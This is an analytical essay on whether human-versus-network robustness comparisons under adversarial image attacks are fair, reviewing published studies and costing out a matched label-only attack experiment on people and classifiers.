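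## Should a fair comparison weaken the attack on machines or strengthen the attack on people?

Reznik and colleagues' networks matched people's answers 13 to 23 points less often on pictures that a search had aimed at the networks, and no search had aimed at the people. A tester who objects to this imbalance can stop aiming at the networks or find a way to aim at the people. The tester can also keep the imbalance, since attackers outside the laboratory do have more access to networks than to people. Any of these choices could reasonably count as fair, but they answer different questions.

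| What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Gives networks only the attacks that people face | Do people and networks share a capacity, such as telling pandas from gibbons? |
| Gives people the strongest attack available | How badly can each do in the worst case? |
| Leaves each target in its real situation | Which is the safer choice for a particular job? |

Suppose a customs office must choose between a network and an inspector to spot ivory in photographs of parcels. A tester could check whether both can recognise ivory at all by adding the same blur and dirt to every photograph and counting mistakes. To learn how many mistakes an attacker could cause, the tester would attack the network through its gradients and the inspector through the best available surrogate. To predict what smugglers will do, the tester would consider that they can buy the software and practise on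 it at home, but can't practise on the inspector.

The network could make fewer mistakes than the inspector on the dirty photographs and still be the worse choice against smugglers. The worst-case test might be inconclusive, because if the inspector resists the attack, the reason may be a poor surrogate.

### Performance and competence

The best-developed case for testing shared capacity comes from the study of infants and animals. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from Noam Chomsky's linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the right form and has made a performance error, while an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence.

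Developmental psychologists have learned to separate what babies know from what they can do. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they did not know that things fall. But when they watch puppet shows in which some objects rest on a surface and others float unsupported, they stare longer at the floating ones. They apparently know that things fall, and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

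Sometimes a difference remains after the comparison is made fairer. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee who lived with a human family. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

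Firestone wants researchers to treat machines as they treat infants and chimpanzees, and makes three recommendations.

1. **Limit machines like humans.** A network receives the exact numbers in an image file, while a person looks at a screen through an imperfect eye. If the eye or the screen loses the perturbation, the person's correct answer shows little about how the mind works. The simulated retina that Elsayed and colleagues put in front of their classifiers is his example.
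2. **Limit humans like machines.** A person can describe a strange pattern as "vertical bars on a swirling background", but a classifier has to pick one of its labels. Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction, and people then agreed with the network more often than chance.
3. **Fit the task to the target.** Psychologists who study reward give water to rats, stickers to children and money to adults. Similarly, Ullman and colleagues had used people's answers to choose the crops that they showed to programs. When other researchers let networks' own answers determine the crops, Firestone reports, the networks' accuracy dropped as sharply as people's had.

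Firestone's recommendations support both weakening the attack on machines and strengthening the attack on people. Putting a retina in front of a network restricts what the attacker can use against it. Giving people less time or fewer answers makes them easier to fool. Applied to attacks, his recommendation to fit the task to the target would mean designing an attack specifically for people, with as much care as white-box attacks get. Firestone does not extend it to attacks, however. His recommendations cover what the target sees, how it may answer and which task it gets, but not the attacker's knowledge or number of tries.

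His case studies are also weaker than he suggests. He writes that people classify Elsayed and colleagues' altered cat as a dog when they see it briefly, but the altered pictures raised people's error rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points. The later reanalysis of Zhou and Firestone's data found much lower average agreement with the machine than the headline figures suggested.

His example of a difference that survives fair testing is stronger. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks on simple drawings of shapes. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People learned one of these same-or-different problems from six examples, while the best network was not reliably above chance after a million.

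Firestone considers several explanations for why the networks did worse than people. Limits of human eyesight can't explain the gap, because people did better. Both sides had the same two answers to choose from. The task doesn't seem to favour people in particular, since ducklings, pigeons and insects manage similar ones. Attacker access can't explain the gap either, because there was no attacker. He limits the conclusion to networks of this kind, and mentions another design that solved such problems by inefficient brute force.

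### An inflated picture of people

Buckner objects that critics doubt machines more than they doubt the human standard. He calls this bias anthropofabulation, which means judging animals or machines by an exaggerated idea of human ability that comes from introspection and cultural tradition.

Critics complain that networks need too much data, break easily, can't be understood from outside, and learn tricks that earn a reward without solving the problem. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, the published version of Buckner's argument, answers all four complaints by looking for the same bias in each. His clearest example is the complaint that networks need millions of labelled photographs, while a child learns what a toy is from a single encounter. Buckner replies that ten minutes with a toy gives an infant views from many angles, which the brain replays and recombines during sleep. He estimates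 that the encounter supplies tens of thousands of training examples.

For pictures, he suggests that a network's label may describe what something looks like, while a person's label describes what it is. Someone who agrees that a pattern of bars looks like a crossword puzzle may still deny that it is one. The tester would then be comparing a quick impression with a considered judgement. This explanation fits patterns that vaguely resemble their labels better than it fits the altered panda, which few people would say even looks like a gibbon.

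*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that testers overrate people. The researchers gave a pool of 117 people 30 questions from each of nine tests of social and moral reasoning that developers use on language models. On average, people's answers matched the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether a remark was supportive, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

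People don't get perfect scores on such a test, but the low figures may also mean that the official answers are bad. One remark officially labelled "unsupportive" got an average rating of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. These tests used text. For pictures, the best figure is Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that people would correctly classify about 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, when a tester might have assumed 100%.

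Even when corrected to 90%, the human score is about 15 points above the best network's. Buckner's charge is a reason to measure people properly, but not to expect that doing so will close the gap.

### The parity argument

The two sets of objections support a direct answer to the claim that networks do not understand what they classify. It could run like this:

1. An attacker with the access that attackers have to networks could fool people with small changes to a picture.
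2. People understand what a panda is.
3. So a system can understand what a panda is and still be open to such attacks.

Therefore a successful attack on a network does not show that the network fails to understand.

The argument is valid, and almost nobody disputes that people understand what a panda is. But the conclusion also depends on the claim that an attacker with equal access could fool people too, which nobody has been able to test. People do change their answers when the perturbation is large, but the argument requires perturbations of the same size for people and machines, and there is little evidence about how people respond to the sizes that fool ordinary networks.

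It is also possible that equal access would fool people sometimes. Suppose an attack fools every system that doesn't understand, and a share h of the systems that do. Someone starts out undecided, giving even odds that a certain network understands, and then sees the attack succeed. The chance that the network understands is now

h / (1 + h)

People are the only systems that everyone agrees understand pandas, so the rate at which a system that understands pandas would fail, h, is the rate at which people would fail under equal access. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of understanding pandas before the attack, and would certainly fail if it didn't understand them. If h is 1%, the machine's failure lowers that chance to about 1%, and the attack is powerful evidence. If h is 50%, the chance falls to 33%, and if h is 90%, only to 47%. At 100% the attack carries no information. The force of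 the original argument therefore depends on h, which no experiment has measured.

Even at h = 100%, the conclusion only removes one reason for thinking that networks don't understand, without giving any reason to think that they do.

### A person who could be copied

An imaginary case shows what equal access would involve. Ana can tell a panda from a gibbon. A laboratory scans her brain and builds thousands of exact copies. Each copy looks at one altered image of a panda and says which animal it sees. The laboratory then resets the copy to its state at the time of the scan.

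A laboratory could do things to a scan of Ana's brain that nobody can do to a person. Copying it removes the limit on time. At an earlier estimate of 1,600 answers per usable label, the first round of a HopSkipJump attack would keep one viewer busy for about 133 hours, while 160,000 copies could finish it in three seconds. Restoring the copies removes memory and tiredness, and perhaps some of the noise in their answers. If the laboratory can also read every connection in the scan, it can compute the gradient of Ana's answer directly instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

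Now the laboratory shows its best picture to the real Ana. Suppose she says "gibbon". She knew what a panda was before the scan, and the scan didn't change that, so someone who understands pandas has made the same mistake that people hold against networks. If instead the laboratory tries everything and she always says "panda", the claim that small changes don't fool people would have the strongest support it could get. We can't tell from the case which would happen, but it shows that what an attacker can do to Ana depends on the attacker's equipment as well as on Ana.

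A critic could object that restoring the copies, besides helping the attacker, stops them from looking again, noticing a pattern and learning, and that understanding may show itself over time in those ways. The objection has some merit, since a strong Go player who lost to the ring attack would probably watch for rings afterwards. But people with severe amnesia, who can't form new memories of events, still know what a panda is. So although memory helps a person recover from a mistake, it doesn't seem necessary for understanding the picture in front of them.

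The talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* describes a milder way to strengthen the attack on people. The speaker imagines someone generating video, audio and text live, tailored to one person's brain using that person's online history, and predicts, "I wouldn't stand a chance." This is a researcher's guess, and no experiment tested it. It also concerns persuasion, which need not involve mistaking one thing for another, as when an advertisement persuades someone to buy a brand of soda.

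### Errors that differ in size and kind

The usual reply to the parity argument is that although people and networks may both make mistakes, networks make them after much smaller changes to the input, and in stranger ways.

The argument from perturbation size is strongest for ordinary networks. The perturbation that made GoogLeNet label a panda a gibbon altered pixel values by less than one step out of 255, while the attack that changed 90% of people's answers altered them by about 20 steps. The comparison is crude because the first figure comes from a single picture and the second is an average over many. Still, an attack on people would have to become more than twenty times as efficient to close this gap, and refitting the surrogate to a monkey's neurons made that attack only 2.7 times as strong.

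The point about size is much weaker for adversarially trained networks, because the difference in access could explain the whole factor of two between people and the gray-box network.

Differences in the kinds of errors that networks and people make don't depend so much on the attacker. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, point out that networks and people often misclassify different pictures even when their overall accuracy is similar. ImageNet-trained networks rely more on texture and people more on shape. Even a brain-inspired network with feedback connections made errors like those of other networks and unlike those of people. Similarly, on generated pictures, robust networks that nobody had targeted still matched people 14 percentage points less often than people matched each other.

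All this shows that networks reach their answers differently from people, but it may not show that they lack understanding. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which get as many answers right as people do, from human-like ones, which also share people's errors and uncertainty. A system could be human-level without being human-like. Firestone adds that people themselves disagree radically about some pictures, such as the photograph of a dress that some see as black and blue and others as white and gold, and nobody takes this disagreement as evidence that either group can't see.

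Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest studying networks as if they were another visual species. For example, some networks recognise objects without first separating them from the background, so that step can't be necessary for recognition, and researchers can ask why people seem to use it. On this view, researchers learn more from the differences than from the similarities, and they don't need to decide which species understands.

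To restore the original conclusion, the critic has to add that such errors come from relying on the wrong features. Buckner disputes this, citing research suggesting that the features that mislead networks also predict the right label on new photographs, and that people may miss them only because their eyes aren't sharp enough. Similarly, bats may build mental maps from echoes, and it would be parochial to insist that only animals that navigate by sight can have such maps.

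But predicting the right label isn't always enough to show that someone knows what a thing is. A man who picks out photographs of pandas by looking for one zoo's watermark will do well on new photographs from that zoo, but he will also call a watermarked picture of a bus a panda. Most of us would say that he doesn't know what a panda is. It is unclear whether the fine detail that networks use is more like the watermark or more like the panda's fur. Counting mistakes can't settle this, however much access the attacker has.

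The reply that human and machine vulnerabilities differ in kind is enough to show that current networks are poor copies of human vision. It supports Mitchell's careful wording, that networks do not understand "in the human sense", better than it supports the claim that they do not understand at all.

### When access is part of the target

A blunter objection to levelling the access is that software really can be copied, reset and inspected, in the products that companies sell as well as in the laboratory. A comparison that takes these features away therefore describes a network that doesn't exist.

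This is right for practical risk. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) describes an attacker who sends the same input repeatedly instead of searching for a better one. It calls this the "nag factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. The attacker needs to see only the label. If a defence makes random choices and errs on 5% of tries, the attacker has a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 tries and a 90% chance in 45. This attack is harder to use on a human inspector, who will call a supervisor after seeing the same parcel 45 times.

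Copies of a network also share its weaknesses. If two hundred customs offices run the same network, one altered photograph can get past all of them, whereas a trick that fools one inspector may not fool the others. Buckner accepts this part of the case. He disputes what adversarial examples show about networks' intelligence, but grants that they still matter in practice because malicious people can exploit them.

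The objection has less force when the attacker's access depends on how the system is set up. An attacker who relies on repeated queries needs them to be cheap and free of risk, and an operator can charge for queries, log them or close the account. These measures don't change the network itself, so a test of practical risk should cover the whole service, not just the network.

The objection is also irrelevant to the question about understanding. If Ana could be copied, a security officer would have good reason to take her off the parcel desk, but being copyable would not be evidence that she no longer knew what ivory looks like.

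### The same masked pictures for people and networks

A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, relies on the gap between the two in their real situations. Its designers don't need to hide the changes they make to images, so some cover photographs with a visible grid of shapes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (September 2025) showed such pictures to both people and networks.

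The masks were regular patterns of hexagons at three strengths, measured as opacity from 0 to 255, so 128 is about half opaque. Six participants each classified 25 pictures per strength. Five networks classified the complete collection, choosing only from the ten categories that the participants had, in line with Firestone's advice to give both sides the same options.

| Accuracy (%) | No mask | Opacity 64 | Opacity 96 | Opacity 128 |
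|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-50 trained on a similar mask | 99.9 | 99.1 | 97.4 | 87.2 |
| DINOv2-B | 100.0 | 99.3 | 95.8 | 86.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.3 | 96.3 | 87.4 | 69.1 |
| ViT-B-16 | 99.7 | 98.2 | 90.0 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 99.9 | 89.3 | 52.1 | 26.2 |

The researchers write that people did better at every strength, but in their figures three of the five networks beat people at opacity 64, and one did at 96. People beat every network only under the strongest mask, at opacity 128. The differences at the lower strengths are too small to mean much, because six people judging 25 pictures gave only 150 answers at each strength. People got four wrong at opacity 64 and ten at 128. If the answers were independent, the standard error at 128 would be about 2 points, so the 6-point lead there is probably real.

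They also write that the best networks misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people identify correctly, but 13% is the share of all pictures that the two best networks got wrong under the strongest mask. People got 6.7% wrong. The networks classified thousands of pictures that no participant saw, so the figures can't show how many of the networks' mistakes were on pictures that people got right.

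Nobody used a network's gradients to make these masks, but the researchers picked the hexagon mask because, of the masks they had tried, it caused the most mistakes in some of their 36 networks. They did not look for the mask that causes the most mistakes in people. The choice of mask made a large difference. When DINOv2-B had to choose among 1,000 categories, the strongest version of the mildest mask turned 12.6% of its correct answers into mistakes, and the hexagons did so for 60.2%.

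The design goes back to Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024), who tuned it more deliberately in *Seeing Through the Mask*. They imitated the patterns on hCaptcha, a commercial CAPTCHA service, and tried many combinations of density and opacity on a version of CLIP, looking for settings that greatly lowered its accuracy while keeping an image-quality score calculated by formula high. They also tried adding a gradient perturbation but left it out because it generally made the results worse.

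Jabary and colleagues concluded that "machines have not caught up with humans – yet", but they tested no humans and left a detailed human evaluation to future work. The 2025 study includes a small human evaluation that used a mask from the same family. Humans and machines saw the same kind of picture, but a search that used networks had picked the mask, so the two were not treated equally.

The choice of networks, by contrast, favored people. In the test with 1,000 categories, DINOv2-G, a larger relative of DINOv2-B, lost only 18.3% of its correct answers to the strongest hexagons, compared with 60.2% for DINOv2-B. DINOv2-G might well have matched people, but it was not among the five networks that the researchers compared with them.

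The researchers trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for three more passes through its training photographs, with half of them under a coarser mask of triangles at opacity 64. Its accuracy under the strongest hexagons rose from 26.2% to 87.2%. People have spent their lives looking at animals through fences and leaves, so the ordinary network's low score partly reflects its lack of similar experience.

But the retrained network made more mistakes again when the masks came in new colours, and no one tested people on those. Retraining also changes a network's weights, so the higher score shows what this design can learn from masked pictures. It doesn't show that the ordinary network already had the ability but failed to display it, as the babies did when they dropped their toys.

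## How would one run a matched comparison?

Suppose an experimenter has about $1,000 and wants to test whether people resist small changes to photographs better than networks do. At $12 an hour and three seconds per answer, the money buys 100,000 answers, or 500 from each of 200 people in 25-minute sessions. The experimenter gives an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one the same number of queries. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but planning it shows which conditions an experimenter can match and what matching each one requires.

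| Decision | Choice in the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The attack lowers people's accuracy at telling dogs from cats less than it lowers the adversarially trained network's |
| Access | One label per query and nothing else |
| Queries | 100,000 per target: 80,000 to search for changes and 20,000 to test them |
| Memory | None, as far as possible |
| Viewing and answers | Two buttons, with each target right about 75% of the time on unaltered photographs |
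| Size | Total length of up to 12, or about 8 steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly |
| Mistake | An answer that differs from the one people give with unlimited time |
| Report | Lost accuracy, plotted against queries and against size |

### The claim and the access

A matched comparison starts with the claim because the claim determines which targets to test, and a result for one network may not hold for others. Firestone's example of a difference that survives fair testing shows this risk. Nine convolutional networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, and other writers cited this as a limit of all networks that pass information in one direction only. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Christina Funke and her co-authors point out that those networks had at most six layers. They trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on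 ImageNet, on the same kind of problem, and it reached high accuracy with 28,000 pictures, while the earlier team had used a million.

For attacker access, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo considered a gray-box test the fairest comparison, but a surrogate resembles the gray-box network more than it resembles a person. An attack that uses only labels avoids this problem because it needs no surrogate, and both people and networks can give labels. A slider from 0 to 100, which Ying and colleagues used with their participants, would give the attacker more information than a label, but a rating of 70 may not mean the same thing from a person as from a network.

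The experimenter can make a network's answers vary as a person's do by drawing each label at random according to the network's probabilities. A network that gives "dog" a probability of 70% then answers "dog" about seven times in ten. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) adapted the HopSkipJump attack to targets like this in *PopSkipJump*. They write that attacks using only labels can work on anything an attacker can query often enough, "in principle, even humans", though they tested only networks.

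Their results show why a human experiment can't use the original HopSkipJump attack. When they replaced one in twenty of a digit-reading network's answers with a random wrong label, the typical change the attack needed grew from 0.006 to 0.022 on their scale. Their own version still needed only 0.006, with roughly as many queries. At high noise levels, though, it could need a million queries for a single picture of at most 3,072 values. The experimenter has 100,000 queries for all the photographs together, and each photograph has 150,528 values.

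### Viewing time, answers and mistakes

Funke and her co-authors note that viewing time has no direct equivalent in a network that keeps no memory from one picture to the next. The experimenter can instead match the error rate on unaltered photographs. For people, this means shortening the display in a pilot until the average viewer is right about 75% of the time. For a network, it means dividing the raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, before turning them into probabilities and drawing a label from them. A higher temperature makes the labels more random.

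The setting is exact for the network but only approximate for people. One viewer may get 90% right at the chosen display time and another 60%, and some will look away. The equipment also adds error. Elsayed and colleagues measured their laboratory display times with a light sensor and found them accurate to within 4 milliseconds. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an error of about 10 milliseconds for an online experiment, across different browsers and screens. That is a sixth of a 63-millisecond flash but a twentieth of a 200-millisecond one, so an online version should use the longer display if viewers still make enough mistakes.

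Viewers can choose between two buttons during the search, because a forced choice picks up small influences. In the final test, the experimenter could give half of the viewers a third button, as Borji did with one marked "Cannot tell". He added it because a forced choice mixes recognition with lucky guesses, and a viewer who recognises nothing still gets about half of the answers right with two buttons. The experimenter can also let the network decline to answer when its top probability is below a threshold, set so that it declines as many unaltered photographs as people do.

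The experimenter must also exclude photographs that contain incidental cues to the correct answer. Elsayed and colleagues removed pictures with large green lawns because almost all of them showed dogs. They also compressed each photograph's pixel values into the range 40 to 215 so that adding the pattern never pushed a value past black or white. The networks should see the same prepared photographs as the human participants.

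Measuring the size of a change by its total length makes the results comparable with those of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, who used the same measure, but it doesn't follow human perception. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, 2019) describes an alternative in which people judge how close two images look while a search for adversarial examples is running. This would make the size limit more meaningful, but each judgement would use up an answer that could have gone into the search.

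To apply the rule for mistakes, the experimenter needs another group of viewers with unlimited time. If most of them call an altered dog a cat, the experimenter should count that picture separately for every target. With 500 altered pictures for each of three targets and ten viewers per picture, this check requires 15,000 more answers and costs $150.

### What 100,000 answers can find

On each search trial, the attacker adds a random pattern to a photograph and records whether the viewer answers "cat" or "dog". The attacker then adds up the patterns that drew "cat", subtracts those that drew "dog", and scales the result to the permitted length. The attacker tests this change on new viewers, because a search through noisy answers favours patterns that did well by luck. So 160 people take part in the search and 40 others in the test.

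Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a formula for how well such a search aims:

cos θ ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1) / (n α²))

Here θ is the angle between the direction found and the best one, d is the number of values in the image, and n is the number of answers. The quantity α measures how strongly a typical random pattern pushes the answers when they count as +1 and −1. If such a pattern changes the share of "cat" answers by m, then α is 2m, and for budgets this small the formula is close to

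cos θ ≈ 2m √(n/d)

As with the adding classifier, a perfectly aimed change shifts the answers about √d times as far as a typical random pattern of the same length. The change that the search finds therefore shifts them by about

√d × m × 2m √(n/d) = 2m²√n

The number of values cancels out, so the result depends only on the number of answers and on how strongly random patterns affect the target. The experimenter can measure m for a network as precisely as needed, but nobody has measured it for people. The table assumes that m is 1 percentage point for people, 2 for the adversarially trained network and 10 for the ordinary one. It gives the expected loss of accuracy, in percentage points, when the attacker divides the 80,000 search answers among different numbers of photographs.

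| Photographs | Times a viewer sees each one | Answers per photograph | People | Adversarially trained network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 80,000 | 5.7 | 23 | Over 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 8,000 | 1.8 | 7.2 | Over 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 800 | 0.6 | 2.3 | Over 50 |
| 500 | 1 | 160 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 25 |

In the final test, half of the 20,000 answers are for pictures with the attacker's patterns, and half are for the same photographs with the patterns upside down. At 75% accuracy, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the test can reliably detect only losses in accuracy above roughly 1.2 points.

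The budget is easily enough to show that the ordinary network is vulnerable, even with 160 queries per photograph. For people, an effect is detectable only if each viewer sees the same photograph 50 times or more. By then most viewers will remember what it shows, and their answers will no longer depend much on the pattern. If each viewer instead sees each photograph once, the expected loss for people is 0.25 points, which is too small to detect. The experimenter could not then distinguish these viewers from people whom no attack could fool.

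Equal budgets also exaggerate differences between targets. In the example, people are half as sensitive to random patterns as the adversarially trained network, but they lose a quarter as much accuracy, because the loss depends on the square of m. A less sensitive target is harder to move, and the attacker also learns less from its answers about which way to push. To cause the same loss in people as in that network, the attacker would need sixteen times as many search answers, which would cost about $13,000.

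Better patterns would help more than extra participants. Suppose the attacker changes all the pixels in each 7-by-7 square together, and these coarse patterns move viewers three times as far as pixel-by-pixel static. The expected loss becomes nine times as large. Even if each viewer sees each photograph only once, that is 2.3 points, which the test would detect. Such a gain is plausible because the eye blurs fine patterns away from the centre of gaze. But networks may respond more to fine patterns, so the attacker should use the same number of pilot queries to choose the best kind of pattern for each target. If m for people is only a tenth of a point, the expected loss is a hundredth of the figures in the table, and no ordinary laboratory could detect it this way.

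The budget also has to cover careless participants. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 500 answers from each of 400 people reading handwritten digits, and excluded 154 of the people for failing check questions. At that rate, the experimenter would need about 325 recruits to keep 200, and the cost would rise to about $1,600. Reznik and colleagues excluded only 4 of 64. Checks also take up trials. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo used 30 of the 130 trials in each session for practice, attention checks and unaltered photographs. Giving up the same share of the search answers would reduce the attacker's effect by only about 12%, because the effect grows with the square root of the number of answers.

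### An average viewer

A pool of participants is like a frozen target in one respect, because each new person has no memory of the pictures that earlier people saw. But the attack is then aimed at an average viewer, who may not resemble anyone in the pool. Ying and colleagues note that for the photograph of the dress whose colours people disagree about, the average answer suggests great uncertainty, even though each person is quite sure.

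The same could happen with an altered dog. If half of the viewers always say "dog" and the other half always say "cat", the pooled answers look like those of one viewer who guesses, but no small pattern changes anybody's answer. The experimenter can detect this by showing each person some pictures twice. A viewer who is guessing will give a different answer about half the time, while one who is sure will almost never do so. Reznik and colleagues repeated 30 of each participant's pictures, though they used the repeats to find careless participants.

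*Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) explains that psychologists who study perception often instead use few people and many trials, to find each observer's biases. In that study, each person gave 300 answers about pictures that could be seen as either of two animals, such as a duck or a rabbit. If one viewer supplied all 80,000 search answers, the attack would be aimed at a real person. But this would take 67 hours, or 160 sessions of 25 minutes, and the viewer would remember the photographs. Zhou and Firestone asked whether training would make people better at deciphering adversarial images, and 160 sessions might have that effect.

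The experimenter could use the 80,000 answers to fit a surrogate to each target and follow the surrogate's gradient, instead of searching with random patterns. This uses the answers more efficiently because the surrogate has already learned a lot about photographs. Wei and colleagues fitted several networks to people's answers about ambiguous digits. For one network, the fitting raised the correlation between its uncertainty about a digit and how much people disagreed about that digit from 0.08 to 0.74.

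But a surrogate may fit one target better than another, and then the attacks are no longer equal. A ResNet-50 can probably copy another ResNet-50 more closely than it can copy a person, although it might copy people better than it copies a network of very different design. The experimenter can check this by reporting the loss each surrogate predicted next to the measured loss. If the surrogates predict a loss of 20 points for both targets, but the measured loss is 18 for the network and 5 for people, the attack on people was probably weaker.

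### Reporting the result

A success rate alone doesn't show how much effort an attack took. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) reports both for an attack on a face-recognition program. When the size of the change to each picture was limited to 10, the attack succeeded 76% of the time and took 5,287 queries on average. With a limit of 18, it succeeded 98.6% of the time and took 2,644. Eleven people also voted on whether each picture had been altered, and the majority was right 47% of the time at the lower limit and 61% at the higher one. This measures whether people notice the change, but a matched comparison also needs to record whether they mistake one face for another.

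In the example, the attacker should save the patterns found after 20,000 and 80,000 search answers. By the formula, four times as many answers should double the loss. If the loss is still rising at the end, the final figure is only a lower bound, because more answers would have produced a larger loss.

Testing several sizes shows where each target starts to fail, but it leaves fewer answers for each size. With four sizes, each half of the comparison has 2,500 answers per size, and the smallest detectable loss rises from about 1.2 points to 2.4. The experimenter may do better to test only two sizes, with more answers for each.

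Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn against comparing accuracy under attack when the targets have different amounts of noise, because the targets' accuracies already differ before the attack. They prefer to report the size of the adversarial pattern at which the wrong answer becomes as likely as the right one. They could calculate this size because they had the networks' exact probabilities. For people, the experimenter would have to estimate it by enlarging the pattern until viewers choose "cat" half the time. Matching every target at 75% accuracy before the attack reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since people's accuracy will drift during a session.

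### Checks on the comparison

One of the five checks that Funke and her co-authors propose for comparisons of people and machines is to give both sides the same conditions. Ullman and colleagues had used people's answers to search for the smallest recognisable crops of pictures. Funke's team repeated the search using the answers of a network that classifies pictures from patches 33 pixels wide. The team repeatedly cropped or blurred each picture, keeping the best version each time, until the network gave the right answer a probability below 50%.

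On the original photographs, the network's recognition dropped by 99 points at the next smaller crop, compared with 71 for people, so the difference that Ullman and colleagues had reported disappeared once crops were selected separately for the network and for people. These figures don't show that the network fails more abruptly than a person, because the 99 is a drop in one network's confidence, while the 71 is a drop in the share of viewers who recognised the picture. If each viewer's recognition collapsed at a slightly different crop, that share would fall more gradually than any one person's recognition. In the matched experiment, averaging over viewers would likewise blur any sharp boundaries in individual responses, while a single network's boundaries would stay sharp.

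The other check is whether a finding generalises. Funke's team trained a ResNet-50 to tell pictures that contain a closed outline from pictures that don't. It was right 99.95% of the time, and people were right 88% of the time. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the team changed the colour or width of the lines, which suggests it had not learned what "closed" means. The experimenter should therefore repeat the final test with another pair of animals, another display time and another pair of networks before claiming anything about people and networks in general.

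Ying and colleagues add that an experimenter should draw about as many answers from a model as from the population of people, and compare the whole spread of answers. Otherwise the experimenter is comparing the network's single most likely label with the varied answers of many people. The drawn labels in the example meet this condition. The experimenter should also make sure that viewers interpret the question the same way. If some viewers answer "Is this a dog or a cat?" with the animal they see and others with the one they think the experimenter wants, their answers will vary for a reason unrelated to vision.

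### Conditions in the published experiments

The next table lists the main experiments on people and monkeys by the conditions that a matched comparison has to fix.

| Experiment | Attacker's access | Target's answers used to aim the attack | What the target could remember | Viewing time | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues, people | Transfer from ten image classifiers | None | 140 to 950 trials | 63 or 71 ms, then masks | Flipped pattern, and photographs for which neither answer was right |
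| Veerabadran and colleagues, paired pictures | Transfer from six image classifiers | None | 104 questions | Unlimited | The same two pictures with two different questions |
| Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, people | Transfer from an adversarially trained network | None | 130 trials a session | 200 ms | Patterns from an ordinary network |
| Reznik and colleagues, people | Search on networks only | None | 203 trials | Unlimited | Other viewers' answers, and networks that the search had not targeted |
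| Guo and colleagues, monkey neurons | Surrogate refitted every night | 100,000 samples by the sixth day | Six days, with the two versions of a picture about 25 minutes apart | 100 ms | Direction of change predicted by the previous day's model |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, choices between squares | Surrogate fitted to other people | Each choice, as the person made it | 100 choices, which the adversary exploited | No picture to recognise | Equal rewards for both squares |

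None of the four experiments in which people looked at pictures used their answers to aim the attack. The attacks that did use the target's answers were on a monkey's neurons or on choices between two squares. Nobody appears to have used people's labels to aim small changes to a photograph, although an attack that tolerates noisy labels has existed since 2021.

The table lacks two more combinations. One is an attack on one person's vision that continues over many sessions. The other is an attack on a network that has to answer with noisy single labels, on a budget that people could also meet. In the three experiments that altered photographs for people, the networks gave their usual exact answers.

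Wei and colleagues have come closest to attacking individuals. They fitted a separate network to each of 18 people's answers to about 500 ambiguous digits. For each pair of people, they then generated new digits meant to look like one number to the first person and another to the second, and showed them to both. The two people split between the two intended numbers about 3% more often than on the first-round digits. When they split, the share of cases in which each chose the number intended for them rose by about 12%.

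The effect was small, but it came from only 500 answers per person. Their image generator drew new digits, however, so there was no original picture to stay close to and no limit on the size of the change. To test small changes in the same way, an experimenter could start from a photograph and fit the surrogate to one viewer's answers. That viewer would have to come back for a second session, as Wei and colleagues' participants did.
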